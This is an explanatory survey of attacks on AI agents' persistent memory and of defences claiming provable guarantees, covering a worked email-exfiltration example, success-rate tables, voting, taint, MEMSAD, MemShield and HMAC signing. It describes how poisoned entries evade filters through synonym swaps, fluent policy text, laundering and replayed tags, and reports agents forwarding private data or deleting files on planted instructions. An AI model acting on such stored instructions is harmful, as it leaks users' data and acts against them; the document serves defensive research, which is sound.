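# Certified defences for agent memory: what provable guarantees against stored-instruction attacks can and cannot promise

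## What is a stored-instruction attack, and what would it mean to certify a defence against one?

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as sending email or making payments, on a user's behalf. Many agents now have persistent memory. They save text in one session and read it back in later ones, so the user doesn't have to explain a project or a food allergy twice. Each saved item is called an entry. In a stored-instruction attack, an attacker gets text into this memory that steers the agent in a later session. Most of the literature calls this memory poisoning. Security researchers have demonstrated such attacks outside the laboratory, and *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) lists demonstrations against ChatGPT and Gemini.

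Most defences are tested by running a set of attacks and counting how many succeed. Since 2026, a few have come with a certificate, which is a proof that no attacker in a stated class can cause a stated harm, or can do so only with bounded probability. A certificate's value depends on which attackers and harms it covers, so this section describes the attack first.

### The memory cycle

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes agent memory as three parts: a store, a write function that turns what the model is reading into a change to the store, and a retrieval function that maps a query to a subset of the entries. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) adds the step where the damage occurs, making the cycle write, retrieve and act. Acting may mean only answering a question, or it may mean a sensitive action, which is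 a tool call with outside consequences such as a payment, a changed setting or an outgoing message.

In the write step, an agent may save something because the text it is processing contains a command such as "remember this". It may also follow a standing rule in its system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions) to keep whatever looks useful, summarise a long conversation when space runs out, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In the last three cases, the model selects what to keep. It processes the user's words, web pages and emails as one stream of text, with no reliable marker of who wrote what.

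Das and colleagues built a simulated email assistant and gave it four memory designs in turn:

- Explicit list: the agent adds facts about the user to a list, through a tool, when the user asks it to remember something. The whole list goes into the system prompt at every turn.
- Extracted facts: a second language model distils each turn into short facts and reconciles them with the facts already in the store. The agent then sees the ten most relevant. The benchmark uses the open-source system Mem0 for this.
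- Vector search: software cuts past conversations into chunks of 512 characters and indexes them by meaning. The eight chunks closest to the user's current message come back.
- Sliding window: there is no separate store. The conversation history stays in the model's context, the text it can read at once, and the oldest part drops off when the context is full.

### One attack from start to finish

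The attacker sends the user an email. They choose only the sender name, subject and body, and cannot directly alter the agent's code, the memory store or what the user types. The body contains an instruction to forward any message in which the user discusses tax.

The user asks the assistant to go through the inbox. The assistant reads the email, and the memory system saves the instruction without anything unusual appearing on the user's screen. The instruction has no effect during the next hundred sessions, which are about other things. Then the user asks for help with a tax return and mentions their annual income. The stored instruction is now in the model's context, and the assistant calls its email tool and sends the user's message to the attacker.

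Das and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if all the personal details in the user's message reached the attacker. They used an automated search to write the emails. In each round, a language model proposed eight variants, the researchers scored them in trial runs of the agent, and the better ones became the starting point for the next round, for up to 40 rounds. This makes the attacker adaptive, because the search tailored each email to the system under attack. The researchers then tested the best email on cases that were not used in the search, across five topics (finance, health, legal, tax and identity). Each reported rate is based on 60 runs.

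With no defence, after 100 harmless sessions, the attack success rates were as follows.

| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, using emails tuned on GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Extracted facts | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Vector search | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Sliding window | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| No memory | 5% | 0% | 0% |

On Gemini, the rate was high with no sessions in between, and it did not fall as the gap grew to 100 sessions. The individual figures are imprecise, though. When the researchers shuffled the harmless sessions and repeated the sliding-window test 20 times, 14 repetitions gave 100% and the other six gave much lower rates.

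Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, ran the same benchmark on seven later models. With vector search and no defence, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on Kimi-K2.5, 60% on Gemma-4-31B and 20% on GPT-5.4. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, it never succeeded with any of the memory designs. The danger depends heavily on the model, so it would be wrong to quote "85 to 100%" as the rate for agents in general.

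### Why this is not just prompt injection

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that a model reads, so that the model follows them. A stored-instruction attack usually starts as a prompt injection, but the two are usually distinguished by how long their effects last. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia, who says that the effect of an injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, while a planted memory may come back weeks later in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. A stored instruction therefore has to be written successfully only once, whereas an ordinary injection must be present every time it is to work.

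Das and colleagues point out that a stored payload returns as part of the agent's own remembered context rather than as the output of an email or web tool. Filters on tool outputs therefore don't check it again. The problem is worse in several designs that put memories in the system prompt, because developers train models to give that prompt extra trust.

The longer path also gives the attack more places to fail. Dash and colleagues measured how often attacks wrote to memory, and how often those entries later took effect, on two agents running the model GPT-OSS-120B. On OpenClaw, 34% of attempts left a malicious entry in memory, and 17% of those entries changed the agent's behaviour in a follow-up session. On Hermes, the figures were 67% and 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an end-to-end success rate of roughly 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.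 Dash and colleagues attribute much of the gap to design. Hermes writes to memory more freely and loads its saved memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw searches memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

### Three ways in

The email attack uses one route into memory, and a defence that works against one route can be useless against another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) groups the known attacks by the access the attacker needs.

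The most demanding route for an attacker is to write directly to the store. They might do this through a misconfigured database, a software flaw that lets them run database commands, or a stolen backup they can append to (examples from Sharma, 2026, *SMSR*). They then need to add little text. Sharma cites an earlier attack, AgentPoison, which achieved 62% success with one bad entry among 23,000.

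When many people share one agent's memory, as with a company's internal assistant, a malicious user can corrupt it without breaking into the system. The user holds a normal-looking conversation that leads the agent to record something false, and the agent later gives the false record to a colleague. The MINJA attack works this way, using only queries, and Sharma reports that about 98% of its injections succeeded.

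The last route is outside content that the agent reads, such as the email above, a web page or a shared document. The attacker needs no account or database access. Das and colleagues and Dash and colleagues both limit their scope to this route, excluding stronger kinds of access. That seems right for a personal assistant with one honest user, but too narrow for one that several people share.

The choice of defence depends on who writes the poisoned entry to memory. An attacker may write it directly, but when the poison comes from a malicious user or an email, the agent writes it through its own legitimate channel, so restricting access to the database does not help.

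### What a certificate states

A certificate has four parts: the class of attackers it covers, the budget it allows them, the harm it excludes, and the probability with which that harm may still occur. Sharma gives a definition for agent memory that shows all four. A system is (t, δ)-secure if, for every attacker in the class who injects at most t entries,

Pr[the agent's response to the target query is malicious] ≤ δ.

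The threat model is a description of what the attacker can see, write and change. It includes two classes of attacker. One can write directly to the database but has no credentials, and the other is a legitimate user whose entries go in by the normal path. Both know how the agent and its retrieval work, but neither knows the server's secret key. The budget, t, is the number of bad entries. The harm is a response that asserts a false claim the attacker chose beforehand. For Sharma's own defence, which takes a vote over random samples of memory, δ is 10.4% when t is 1 and retrieval supplies 20 candidate entries.

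The word "every" in that definition covers attackers nobody has thought of yet, so the probability cannot be an average over attackers. In Sharma's theorem, it comes from the defence's own random draws. The δ in the definition applies to one query. If ten users asked the target question and an attacker reached the 10.4% ceiling each time, the chance that at least one user got the malicious answer would be 1 − 0.896¹⁰, or about 67%.

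Another certificate can fill in the same four parts differently. Das and colleagues prove a theorem about a policy that uses taint, a label that marks data as derived from an untrusted source and carries over to anything the agent makes from that data.

| | Sharma's voting defence | Das and colleagues' taint policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Legitimate user of a shared agent | Outsider who controls inbound email |
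| Budget | At most t entries | Any number of emails |
| Harm excluded | A chosen false answer | An outgoing message in a session that has retrieved tainted memory |
| Probability allowed | δ, which rises with t | Zero |

The guarantee in the right-hand column has no budget and no residual probability, but it does not cover false answers. An agent under the taint policy can still give the user bad advice from a poisoned entry, as long as it sends nothing out.

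### Three meanings of "certified"

Both columns of that table come from worst-case theorems. The proof covers every attacker in the class and assumes the outcome that favours the attacker wherever the model's behaviour is unknown. Sharma, for example, assumes that the language model produces the malicious answer every time a bad entry appears in its sample. Real models sometimes don't, so the measured rate should be lower than the bound. It was 8.0% over 450 trials, against a bound of 10.4%.

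Other work uses "certify" for a statistical estimate. *Certifying Robustness of Agent Tool-Selection Under Adversarial Attacks* introduces CATS, a method for testing how well an agent picks the right tool from a large catalogue when somebody adds tools with misleading descriptions. A program generates these misleading tools, observes the agent's choice, and refines them. CATS scores each run as a success or a failure and computes a high-confidence lower bound on the agent's accuracy from many runs. The abstract calls this the agent's worst-case performance, which is too strong because the bound holds only for attacks drawn from that generator. A stronger generator could push accuracy below it.

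The project seems to have changed its mind about which bound to report. *CAGE* (2026) cites a first version, under the name ToolCert, as giving lower bounds. The current paper, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, gives upper bounds instead, and acknowledges that a stronger generator could lead to a smaller one. The calculation is a standard one, the Clopper–Pearson bound: given s successes in n independent runs, find the success rate p at which s or fewer successes would turn up only 5% of the time. With 1,000 runs, about 180 successes put the bound near 20%. That is roughly where four open-weight models ended up after ten rounds of the two most damaging attacks, although they had chosen correctly 71 to 77% of the time on a clean catalogue. (The comparison flatters the attack somewhat, since a run counted as a success only if the agent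 chose well in all ten rounds.)

If an agent succeeds at most 20% of the time against sampled attacks, it also succeeds at most 20% of the time in the worst case, because the worst possible attacker does at least as much harm as the average sampled one. A lower bound on success does not carry over. Sampling can therefore certify that an agent is weak, but not that it is safe from attackers unlike those the generator produces.

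A third term, "machine-checked", describes how a proof was verified. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from the rules of logic. A model checker examines every state that a small model of the system can reach. Louck used a model checker on a model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and found no violation in any of its 3,270 reachable states, but the extension to larger memories relies partly on an argument by hand. Jiang and colleagues used Lean to prove properties of their single-user memory interface over runs of any length. A theorem can be both worst-case and machine-checked, as these are.

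However, the machine checks only a description of the program. Jiang and colleagues say that their Lean proof does not show that a deployed system matches the model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) narrows this gap by proving theorems about the interpreter that calls the language model, but most agents run on ordinary code that nobody has proved anything about. Das and colleagues proved that their taint policy has a failure rate of zero, and they measured zero. But when Jiang and colleagues ran the published code with the model GLM-5, two attacks in twenty succeeded with each of two memory designs. The theorem is still true, but the code did not match the description it covers, because the email search tool marked the session as untrusted in one part of the program while the email sending tool checked another. It is unclear from the logs whether a stored entry or a freshly read email triggered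 the outgoing messages, but the policy should have blocked them either way.

### Why a measured 0% is none of these

Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a 0% success rate in the tests above, even with no defence, but that result is not a certificate. If it rests on twenty cases, the number Jiang and colleagues give for GLM-5, then a true success rate as high as 14% would still produce it one time in twenty. More runs would reduce this uncertainty and give a reasonable statistical bound, but only for attacks of the kind tested.

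Repeating a test does not show how a defence would handle attacks that nobody tried. GPT-5 with extracted facts also scored 0%, but against emails that the search had tuned for GPT-5-mini. On GPT-5-mini, the same memory design failed 85% of the time. Das and colleagues did not repeat the search on GPT-5 because of the cost, and they expect that it would have found more successful attacks. Results also vary widely for A-MemGuard, a defence that compares related memories and drops any that disagree with the consensus. In Sharma's tests, a version of it let through only 3.8% of attacks, compared with 8.0% for Sharma's own certified defence. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, another version let through 70% on Kimi-K2.5 with vector search. The implementations, models and attacks all differed, so neither figure refutes the other. But somebody who had seen only the 3.8% figure would have had no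 warning that the rate could reach 70% elsewhere. A certificate is meant to provide that warning by specifying in advance the conditions under which its figure holds.

Existing defences that offer worst-case guarantees for agent memory are of two kinds. The first assumes that the attacker has planted at most a few entries, and bounds how much those entries can influence a vote. The second records where each entry came from and prevents entries from untrusted sources from causing a sensitive action without approval, however many the attacker plants.

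## Why is it so hard to certify a filter that reads memory entries for signs of attack?

A filter for poisoned memory checks each entry before the agent uses it and discards the bad ones. It may be a list of forbidden phrases, a statistical test or a second language model acting as a judge. Such a filter is hard to certify because exactly the same text can be a legitimate entry in one case and an attack in another. Suppose the memory of a company's assistant contains the entry "the approval limit is now $50,000". If the finance department raised the limit yesterday, the agent needs this entry. If the limit is still $10,000 and a dishonest employee planted the entry, the agent will give colleagues false permission to spend.

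Sharma presents this difficulty as an impossibility theorem. The theorem is stronger than its proof supports, but a simpler argument establishes most of what matters.

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns a filter f that takes a memory entry and a query and returns 1 (show the entry to the agent) or 0 (leave it out). The filter is deterministic, so the same entry and query always produce the same output. It uses only the text and has no information about who wrote the entry.

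An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Retrieval systems compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. Sharma next assumes that for any query and any similarity threshold, some fluent text scores at or above the threshold.

Finally, the attacker has unlimited time and computing power, so it is enough to show that a suitable entry exists, without showing how to find it.

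From these premises, Sharma concludes that every such filter admits some malicious entry, so no worst-case guarantee about the filter can be useful. By the embedding assumption, there is fluent text on the subject of the query. The proof constructs the malicious entry by adding a false claim to this text. If the text is long and the claim short, the embedding hardly changes, and the entry still counts as relevant. It therefore passes the filter, and the agent repeats the claim.

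### What the proof leaves open

The last step doesn't follow, because the proof shows only that the entry passes any test of minimum relevance, while the theorem covers every possible function of the text. A filter that admits only sentences from a fixed list approved by the finance department is a counterexample. It is deterministic, reads only the text, and blocks every false limit, however long the attacker searches. Such a memory would be nearly useless because the agent could never learn anything new, but the theorem doesn't require the filter to be useful. The proof also misses filters that reject an entry for being too close to a query. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) proposes one of these, described below.

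A better argument compares the two cases of the $50,000 entry, one where the claim is true and one where it is false. The filter receives the same text and the same query in both cases, so it admits the entry with the same probability. If it admits 95% of honest updates worded like this, it also admits 95% of the matching lies. This argument applies to both deterministic and randomised filters, provided they classify each entry by its text. It requires no assumption about embeddings, and the attacker needs no computing power, only a genuine policy update to imitate.

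The argument fails if the filter can see something that differs between the two cases. A filter that looks up the limit in the finance department's own records can tell a true entry from a false one. Sharma infers from the theorem that a defence must record provenance when an entry is written. That is too strong, because a reliable outside record would also work. But often no such record exists, since a user's food allergy or the name of their accountant may be written down only in the agent's memory.

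Some systems instead check whether other observations support an entry. SAGE-Mem, described in *Before It Persists*, stores an observation as evidence and promotes it to a belief only when it has enough independent support and no conflicts. To know that two observations are independent, though, the system still needs some information about their provenance.

Random sampling is another way to avoid the theorem. Sharma points out that the theorem does not apply to the voting defence in the same paper, because that defence does not examine the content of entries. It relies on a limit on the number of bad entries.

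*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves an impossibility result with more carefully stated premises, including an efficient attacker and an explicit cryptographic assumption. It covers filters that screen prompts before they reach a language model. The attacker hides a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic construction that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to open. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but a filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. However, the theorem shows only that some models have this weakness, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. The result also doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model. Extra computing power doesn't help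 with the $50,000 entry, because its text contains nothing hidden.

### How filters do in tests

Sharma built a filter that combined a keyword blacklist with checks for statistically unusual text and for entries whose meaning looked out of place. An attack using three entries of fluent company policy, with none of the banned words, succeeded in all 15 scenarios, just as it did with no filter. Even against the crudest attack, which planted direct statements of the false claim, the filter only reduced the successes from 14 to 13. Sharma counts this as confirmation of the theorem, but the filter was a home-made baseline, and its failure can't establish much about other filters.

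The result in Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, is more telling, because the filter there was a good one. Aegis, an open-source memory layer, checks each new entry in four stages: its format, any passwords or other secrets, known injection patterns, and finally a language model's opinion. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in the last stage, it caught 83% of a standard set of indirect prompt injections. It also flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious-looking words. (The abstract gives 1.5%, but that figure belongs to a version without the language model, which caught 62%.)

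Karunanidhi then had a language model write 360 false memories, three for each of 120 questions, in the style of ordinary conversation. In one, the assistant tells the user that they have 15 Spotify playlists, when the true number is 20. Aegis refused none of the 360, even though nobody had tuned them against the filter. The agent's accuracy on the questions fell from 85% to 30%, although the false memories made up only 1.2% of the store.

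GPT-4o-mini made no mistakes as a judge when Gowda asked it to sort poisoned entries from harmless ones, with 20 poisoned and 50 harmless entries for each of three attacks. But those poisoned entries contained phrases such as "override all safety checks", and that wording probably explains much of the gap between this result and the 0 out of 360.

Louck tested whether a different threshold improves a judge, a language model that scores memory entries from 0 to 100 for maliciousness. The defence blocked entries that scored above the threshold. The test covered three models, with 81 attacks and 27 legitimate cases. The attacks used laundering, which passes untrusted content through a step that makes it look trusted, such as the agent's own summary.

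| Blocking threshold | Legitimate actions allowed (of 27) | Attacks that succeeded (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 20 | 23 | 15 |
| 50 | 24 | 18 |
| 75 | all 27 | 21 |
| 100 | all 27 | 45 |

No threshold stopped every attack without blocking everything, and at full utility at least 21 of the 81 attacks (25.9%) still got through. This is what the argument about identical texts would predict, and Louck calls the failure structural. However, the sweep varied only the threshold, so a better judge might still produce better trade-offs. The sample is also small. With 27 legitimate cases, a measured utility of 100% is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

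In Louck's larger study of eight models, which used attacks without laundering, protection depended heavily on the judge. On Claude Opus 4.1, the judge stopped every attack without reducing utility. On GPT-5-chat, it flagged nothing, and attacks succeeded as often as with no defence.

The same difficulty affects stored instructions. A user might reasonably ask an agent to "send the weekly summary to this address", and a thief might plant the same instruction to steal data. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that has a similar problem, even though it watches the agent's operations instead of reading text. In harmless sessions where the agent recalled something from memory and emailed the user's team, the detector raised false alarms up to 57.6% of the time. An attack that steals data through memory uses the same sequence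 of operations and differs only in the recipient's address, which the detector ignores by design.

### MEMSAD: entries that are too relevant

Some filters do come with theorems. Gowda starts from the fact that an agent won't retrieve a poisoned entry unless it is close to the victim's query. A filter might be able to use that closeness to detect the entry.

MEMSAD keeps a history of recent queries. Before storing a new entry, it scores the entry by its highest cosine similarity to any query in the history. It has already scored a set of harmless entries the same way, and those scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ. MEMSAD rejects the new entry if its score is above μ + κσ. Gowda sets κ to 2 in the main tests.

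The central result, called gradient coupling, is that an attacker who shifts an entry's embedding slightly to look less suspicious also makes the entry less likely to be retrieved. This holds when the victim's query is the closest one in the history, because the detector and the retriever then compute the same number. The result applies to continuous movement through the embedding space. The version that Gowda deploys averages the highest similarity with the mean similarity, which weakens the coupling and requires an extra assumption.

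A second result, the certified detection radius, states when detection is certain. Let a be the similarity between the attacker's entry and the victim's query, and b the highest similarity between that query and any harmless reference entry. According to the lemma, MEMSAD always catches the attack if

a − b > κσ + η,

where η is a bound on the error from estimating the threshold with a limited sample. The victim's query must be in the history, and it must not be an outlier there. Gowda warns that a colluding user who fills the history with odd queries can break this condition.

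The proof also assumes, though the lemma doesn't say so, that some harmless entry's similarity to the victim's query is already near the alarm threshold. Suppose the harmless entries are recipes that score around 0.80 against past questions about cooking, with a standard deviation of 0.02, which puts the threshold at 0.84. One past query was about the office VPN, and no recipe has a similarity to it above 0.10. A poisoned VPN entry with a similarity of 0.60 exceeds the harmless maximum by 0.50, and the lemma requires little more than 0.04. MEMSAD still accepts the entry because 0.60 is below the threshold. If the missing condition is added and the calibration error is small, the argument works for the score based on highest similarity alone.

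Even then, the guarantee covers only attackers whose false entries are closer to the question than the true ones. The false $50,000 entry can succeed without being any closer to "what is the approval limit?" than the true $10,000 entry. The gap between them is then roughly zero, and the lemma provides no guarantee.

Gowda acknowledges another limit, the synonym loophole. Swapping a word for a synonym moves the embedding in a jump, so gradient coupling doesn't apply. With four or five swaps per entry, 80% to 100% of poisoned entries evaded detection, and the agent retrieved them as often as before. The swaps changed the similarity by only 0.01 to 0.02, so they can only have helped entries that were already near or below the threshold. The paper's figures also vary with the calibration. In another table, MEMSAD still catches 80% of entries from the MINJA attack after synonym swaps.

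In the main comparison, without any swaps, MEMSAD caught 40% of MINJA's entries and none of AgentPoison's. It caught all of AgentPoison's once the defender had calibrated it on queries containing the attacker's trigger phrase, which a real defender would not normally know.

### MemShield: a bound on false alarms

Gowda also proves a bound on how often MEMSAD rejects harmless entries, but notes that no similar bound on missed attacks follows from it. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026) offer the same kind of guarantee, using a method called conformal calibration.

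MemShield treats the four entries retrieved for a query as one batch. A language model estimates the probability that each entry is malicious, and the highest of the four probabilities becomes the batch's score. To choose a threshold, the defender scores N batches known to be clean.

Suppose N is 30 and the defender sets the threshold at the highest of the 30 scores. Tomorrow's clean batch will be the thirty-first. If the 31 batches are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new one has at most a 1 in 31 chance of scoring higher than all the others. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 3.2%. Setting the threshold at the second-highest score would raise this to 2 in 31, or 6.5%. In general, the defender picks a target rate α and finds the threshold that leaves roughly that share of clean scores above it. Deshmukh and colleagues state the result as

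Pr[score > threshold, given that the batch is clean] ≤ α + 1/(N + 1).

With α at 0.05 and N at 30, the bound is 8.2%.

The method works with any language model because it assumes nothing about the quality of the judge. For the same reason, its bound does not cover missed attacks. When Deshmukh and colleagues used Mistral-7B as the judge, it gave probabilities close to 1 so often that calibration set the threshold at 1.0. No score can exceed 1.0, so the judge raised no false alarms, which satisfied the theorem, but it also caught no attacks. Llama-3.1-70B worked better as a judge but caught only 31% of attacks.

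To bound missed attacks in the same way, a defender would need a sample of attacks exchangeable with the next one. Clean batches may resemble past clean batches, at least until the users or their work change, but an attacker has a strong incentive to write something unlike the sample.

The false-alarm bound holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set of 30 can exceed it. Deshmukh and colleagues tested 48 combinations of model, retriever and dataset, and in 23 of them the false-alarm rate was above their 10% target. The overall rate was 9.6%, above the 8.2% bound. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because it covers only the judge, and MemShield has a second detector that raises false alarms of its own.

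Most of the detection comes from that second detector, which checks whether entries share a writer, arrived close together or carry the same session tag. It never reads their content. In one example, the user asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich. The answer in three of the four retrieved entries is yes, and one writer added all three within four seconds. MemShield flags the batch without using the judge.

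Across the 48 combinations, this detector alone caught 99% of attacks, and the judge alone caught 38%. But these are measured rates for coordinated attacks, in which at least two of the four entries are poisoned. The threat model excludes attacks that plant a single entry. When attackers varied the writer, timing and session tag together, MemShield's detection rate fell to 47%.

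## What does a signature on a memory entry prove?

A record of who wrote an entry, and when, helps a defence only if the attacker can't fake it. Anyone who can write directly to the database can fill in any name and time. The usual way to prevent this is to sign each entry when the agent saves it. Sharma uses signing as the first of two components, and the vote over random samples as the second.

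### How a keyed hash works

Sharma uses a keyed-hash message authentication code, which Krawczyk, Bellare and Canetti (1997) specified in *HMAC*. It is built from a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of bits. The same text always gives the same string, and a small change to the text gives an unrelated one. Anyone can compute a plain hash, so to stop forgers HMAC mixes in a secret key K, a long random number that only the server holds.

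When the agent saves an entry, the server does the following:

1. It joins the entry's content, the session identifier and the time into one message M.
2. It combines K with a fixed pattern of bits called ipad, puts M after the result, and hashes the whole string.
3. It combines K with a second pattern, opad, puts the first hash after the result, and hashes again. The output is the tag, which the server stores with the entry.

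In symbols, with ⊕ for the bitwise combination and ‖ for joining two strings,

tag = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ M)).

The second hash prevents one kind of forgery. With a single pass of a hash function such as SHA-256, someone who had seen the tag for one message could compute a valid tag for certain longer messages that begin with it, without knowing K.

At retrieval, the software recomputes each entry's tag from the stored content, session and time. It passes the entry to the agent only if the new tag matches the one stored with the entry. If someone edits "$10,000" to "$50,000" in the database, the tags no longer match and the software drops the entry.

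The tag that Sharma and others call a signature is weaker than a true digital signature because the same key makes and checks the tags, so every service that can check an entry can also forge one. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft standard from the US standards agency NIST, note that the assurance a tag gives does not transfer to third parties. A company could not use a tag to prove to an outsider that a particular employee planted an entry, since the company could have made the tag itself.

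### What Sharma proves

Sharma's Proposition 1 concerns an attacker who can add entries to the database but doesn't know K. It assumes that, to such an attacker, HMAC with SHA-256 looks like a random function. Under that assumption, the attacker produces a valid tag with probability at most 2⁻²⁵⁶, which Sharma writes as (0, 2⁻²⁵⁶)-security. The zero is best read as meaning that the attacker may add as many entries as they like but none will pass the check, because read literally it would limit them to adding no entries.

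The tiny probability is the chance of guessing one tag in one try. An attacker can make many tries or attack the hash function itself. Sönmez Turan and Brandão credit this version of HMAC with 128 bits of security against forgery, so forging a tag would take about 2¹²⁸ computations. That is still far more than an attacker could carry out, so the correction makes no practical difference.

More importantly, protection against forgery does not extend to copies, because cryptographers count a message as a forgery only if the attacker has not already seen it with its tag. If the finance department cuts the approval limit from $50,000 to $10,000, an attacker with an old backup and write access can paste the $50,000 entry back into the store ten times, tag included, and every copy will verify. The tag also does not cover the entry's embedding, so the attacker could attach a different one and make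 a genuine entry come up for the wrong question.

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested a stricter check that also rejects replays. Each record carries a single-use number and expires after 300 seconds. The check rejected all 750 bad records, 150 each of five kinds: signed with the wrong key, altered after signing, expired, already used, and unsigned. These limits suit a record on its way into memory, but not a stored record that the agent needs to read more than once, perhaps months later. Leong also notes that tags on individual records cannot reveal a deletion, so if an attacker deletes the $10,000 entry, the agent is left with the old one and no sign that anything is missing.

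In Sharma's tests, attacks that wrote to the database without the key succeeded in 93 to 100% of scenarios when there was no defence. With tag checking, none succeeded, including those using the fluent policy text that had got past the heuristic filter every time. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 90%. This result is good evidence that the code works but little evidence of how the model would handle an attack, because the rejected entries never reached the model. Leong makes the same point about the 750 rejections and calls them a test of functional correctness.

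### A valid tag on a poisoned note

In an example from Louck, an agent doing research finds a web page and saves a note about it for later. Suppose an attacker controls the page, and it recommends copying project backups to a certain address. The agent writes in its own words, "Backups for this project go to the following address." The server computes a tag for the note, as it does for every note the agent writes. Weeks later, the user asks about backups. The software retrieves the note, recomputes the tag and finds that it matches, and the agent sends the data to the attacker.

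A valid signature on a memory entry shows that the entry was written through the approved path and that nobody has changed it since. Even when the signing system works correctly, the signature can't show that the entry is true or safe to act on, or that its content came from the agent's user.

In Sharma's tests, when a legitimate user planted false entries through normal interaction, the attack succeeded in 93 to 100% of scenarios, both with no defence and with signatures alone. Individual figures moved up or down by one scenario in 15, which is noise. Signatures also fail when the agent writes the entry. In a separate experiment where the attacker only asked questions, the agent's own signed, poisoned entries reached the retrieval stage in every trial. Ouyang and Hou (2026) found in *MemLineage* that a signature-only defence accepted an agent's signed summary of an untrusted document.

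Leong measured what models do with such a record when its tag is valid and its content asks for files to be deleted. In some trials, the software had already issued a permit to delete files in one folder. When the record named a target inside that folder, the models carried out the deletion in 31 of 42 trials. The true figure is probably higher, since an output limit cut off some of Claude Sonnet 5's calls, and a rerun with a higher limit gave 36 of 42. In another 150 trials without a permit, the models still tried to delete something in 105, and a permit check outside the model blocked every attempt. The record had already passed the tag check, so the protection in those trials came entirely from the permit check.

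Security researchers call this a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. A stronger hash function or a longer key would not prevent this.

### Keys, unsigned writes and lost memories

Even the narrow guarantee depends on how the operator runs the system. Sharma recommends keeping K out of application code and in a secrets manager or a hardware security module, a device that computes tags without releasing the key. This protects the key, but an attacker who can send requests to the signing service gets valid tags without learning K.

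Sharma also warns that any write path that skips signing becomes a bypass. This is not quite right for this design, because an unsigned entry fails the check at retrieval. The first symptom would be missing memories, for instance after somebody imports old records straight into the database. The bypass appears when developers fix this by accepting unsigned entries, or by signing the whole import without knowing where its contents came from.

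Signing memory also leaves other routes to the model open. Leong points out that a fake tool result enters the model's context directly, without becoming a memory record, so the memory check doesn't cover it. Gaps can easily open on the protected route too. Because of a small flaw, Leong's own test program checked a record but then gave the model the original string instead of the stored content it had just verified. The experiment therefore shows that rejected records stay out, but not that the model reads only verified text.

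Changing the key is awkward for an agent that needs to keep its memories. Krawczyk and colleagues advise changing it periodically to limit the damage if it leaks, although they knew of no attack that would dictate how often. Sharma suggests every 30 to 90 days, or at least every seven days to limit the damage from a compromised signing service. In Sharma's design, each change invalidates everything the agent saved before it, so an assistant on a 30-day schedule would lose its record of a user's food allergy at the next change.

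If the operator kept the old key to check old entries, a thief who had stolen it could still forge backdated entries, because the same key both checks and signs. Re-signing the old entries with the new key avoids this, but it might also give valid tags to entries the thief had already planted.

### Ranking entries by where they came from

If a tag can't separate good entries from bad, the system might at least prefer entries from better sources. Aegis, the memory layer that Karunanidhi tested, labels each entry by the channel it arrived through. What the user types counts as internal, with a trust value of 0.7. Web pages, tool outputs and messages from other agents count as untrusted, with a value of 0. At retrieval, Aegis ranks entries by a weighted sum:

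score = w_s × similarity to the query + w_t × trust value + smaller terms.

Ignoring the smaller terms, an internal entry outranks an untrusted one as long as the untrusted entry's similarity advantage is below 0.7 × w_t / w_s. With the default weights (w_t = 0.15, w_s = 0.60), that limit is 0.175. Karunanidhi's false memories echoed the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the default ranking did almost nothing to stop them. Raising w_t to 0.35 and lowering w_s to 0.45 increased the limit to 0.544.

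Karunanidhi then built two more test sets. One added harmless untrusted entries to the poisoned memory. The other had no poisoned entries, but the entries with the correct answers were labelled untrusted. The table shows the agent's accuracy on 120 questions.

| Contents of memory | No trust weighting | w_t = 0.15 | w_t = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison untrusted, everything else internal | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
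| Poison and some harmless entries untrusted | 31.7% | not tested | 70.0% |
| No poison, correct answers untrusted | 85.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

The 70% overstates how well the defence works, because the harmless untrusted entries never contained an answer, and pushing them down the ranking also removed distractions. In the last row, none of the entries with the answers reached the agent for any question. An agent that gets most of its useful knowledge from web research or email would be close to that situation.

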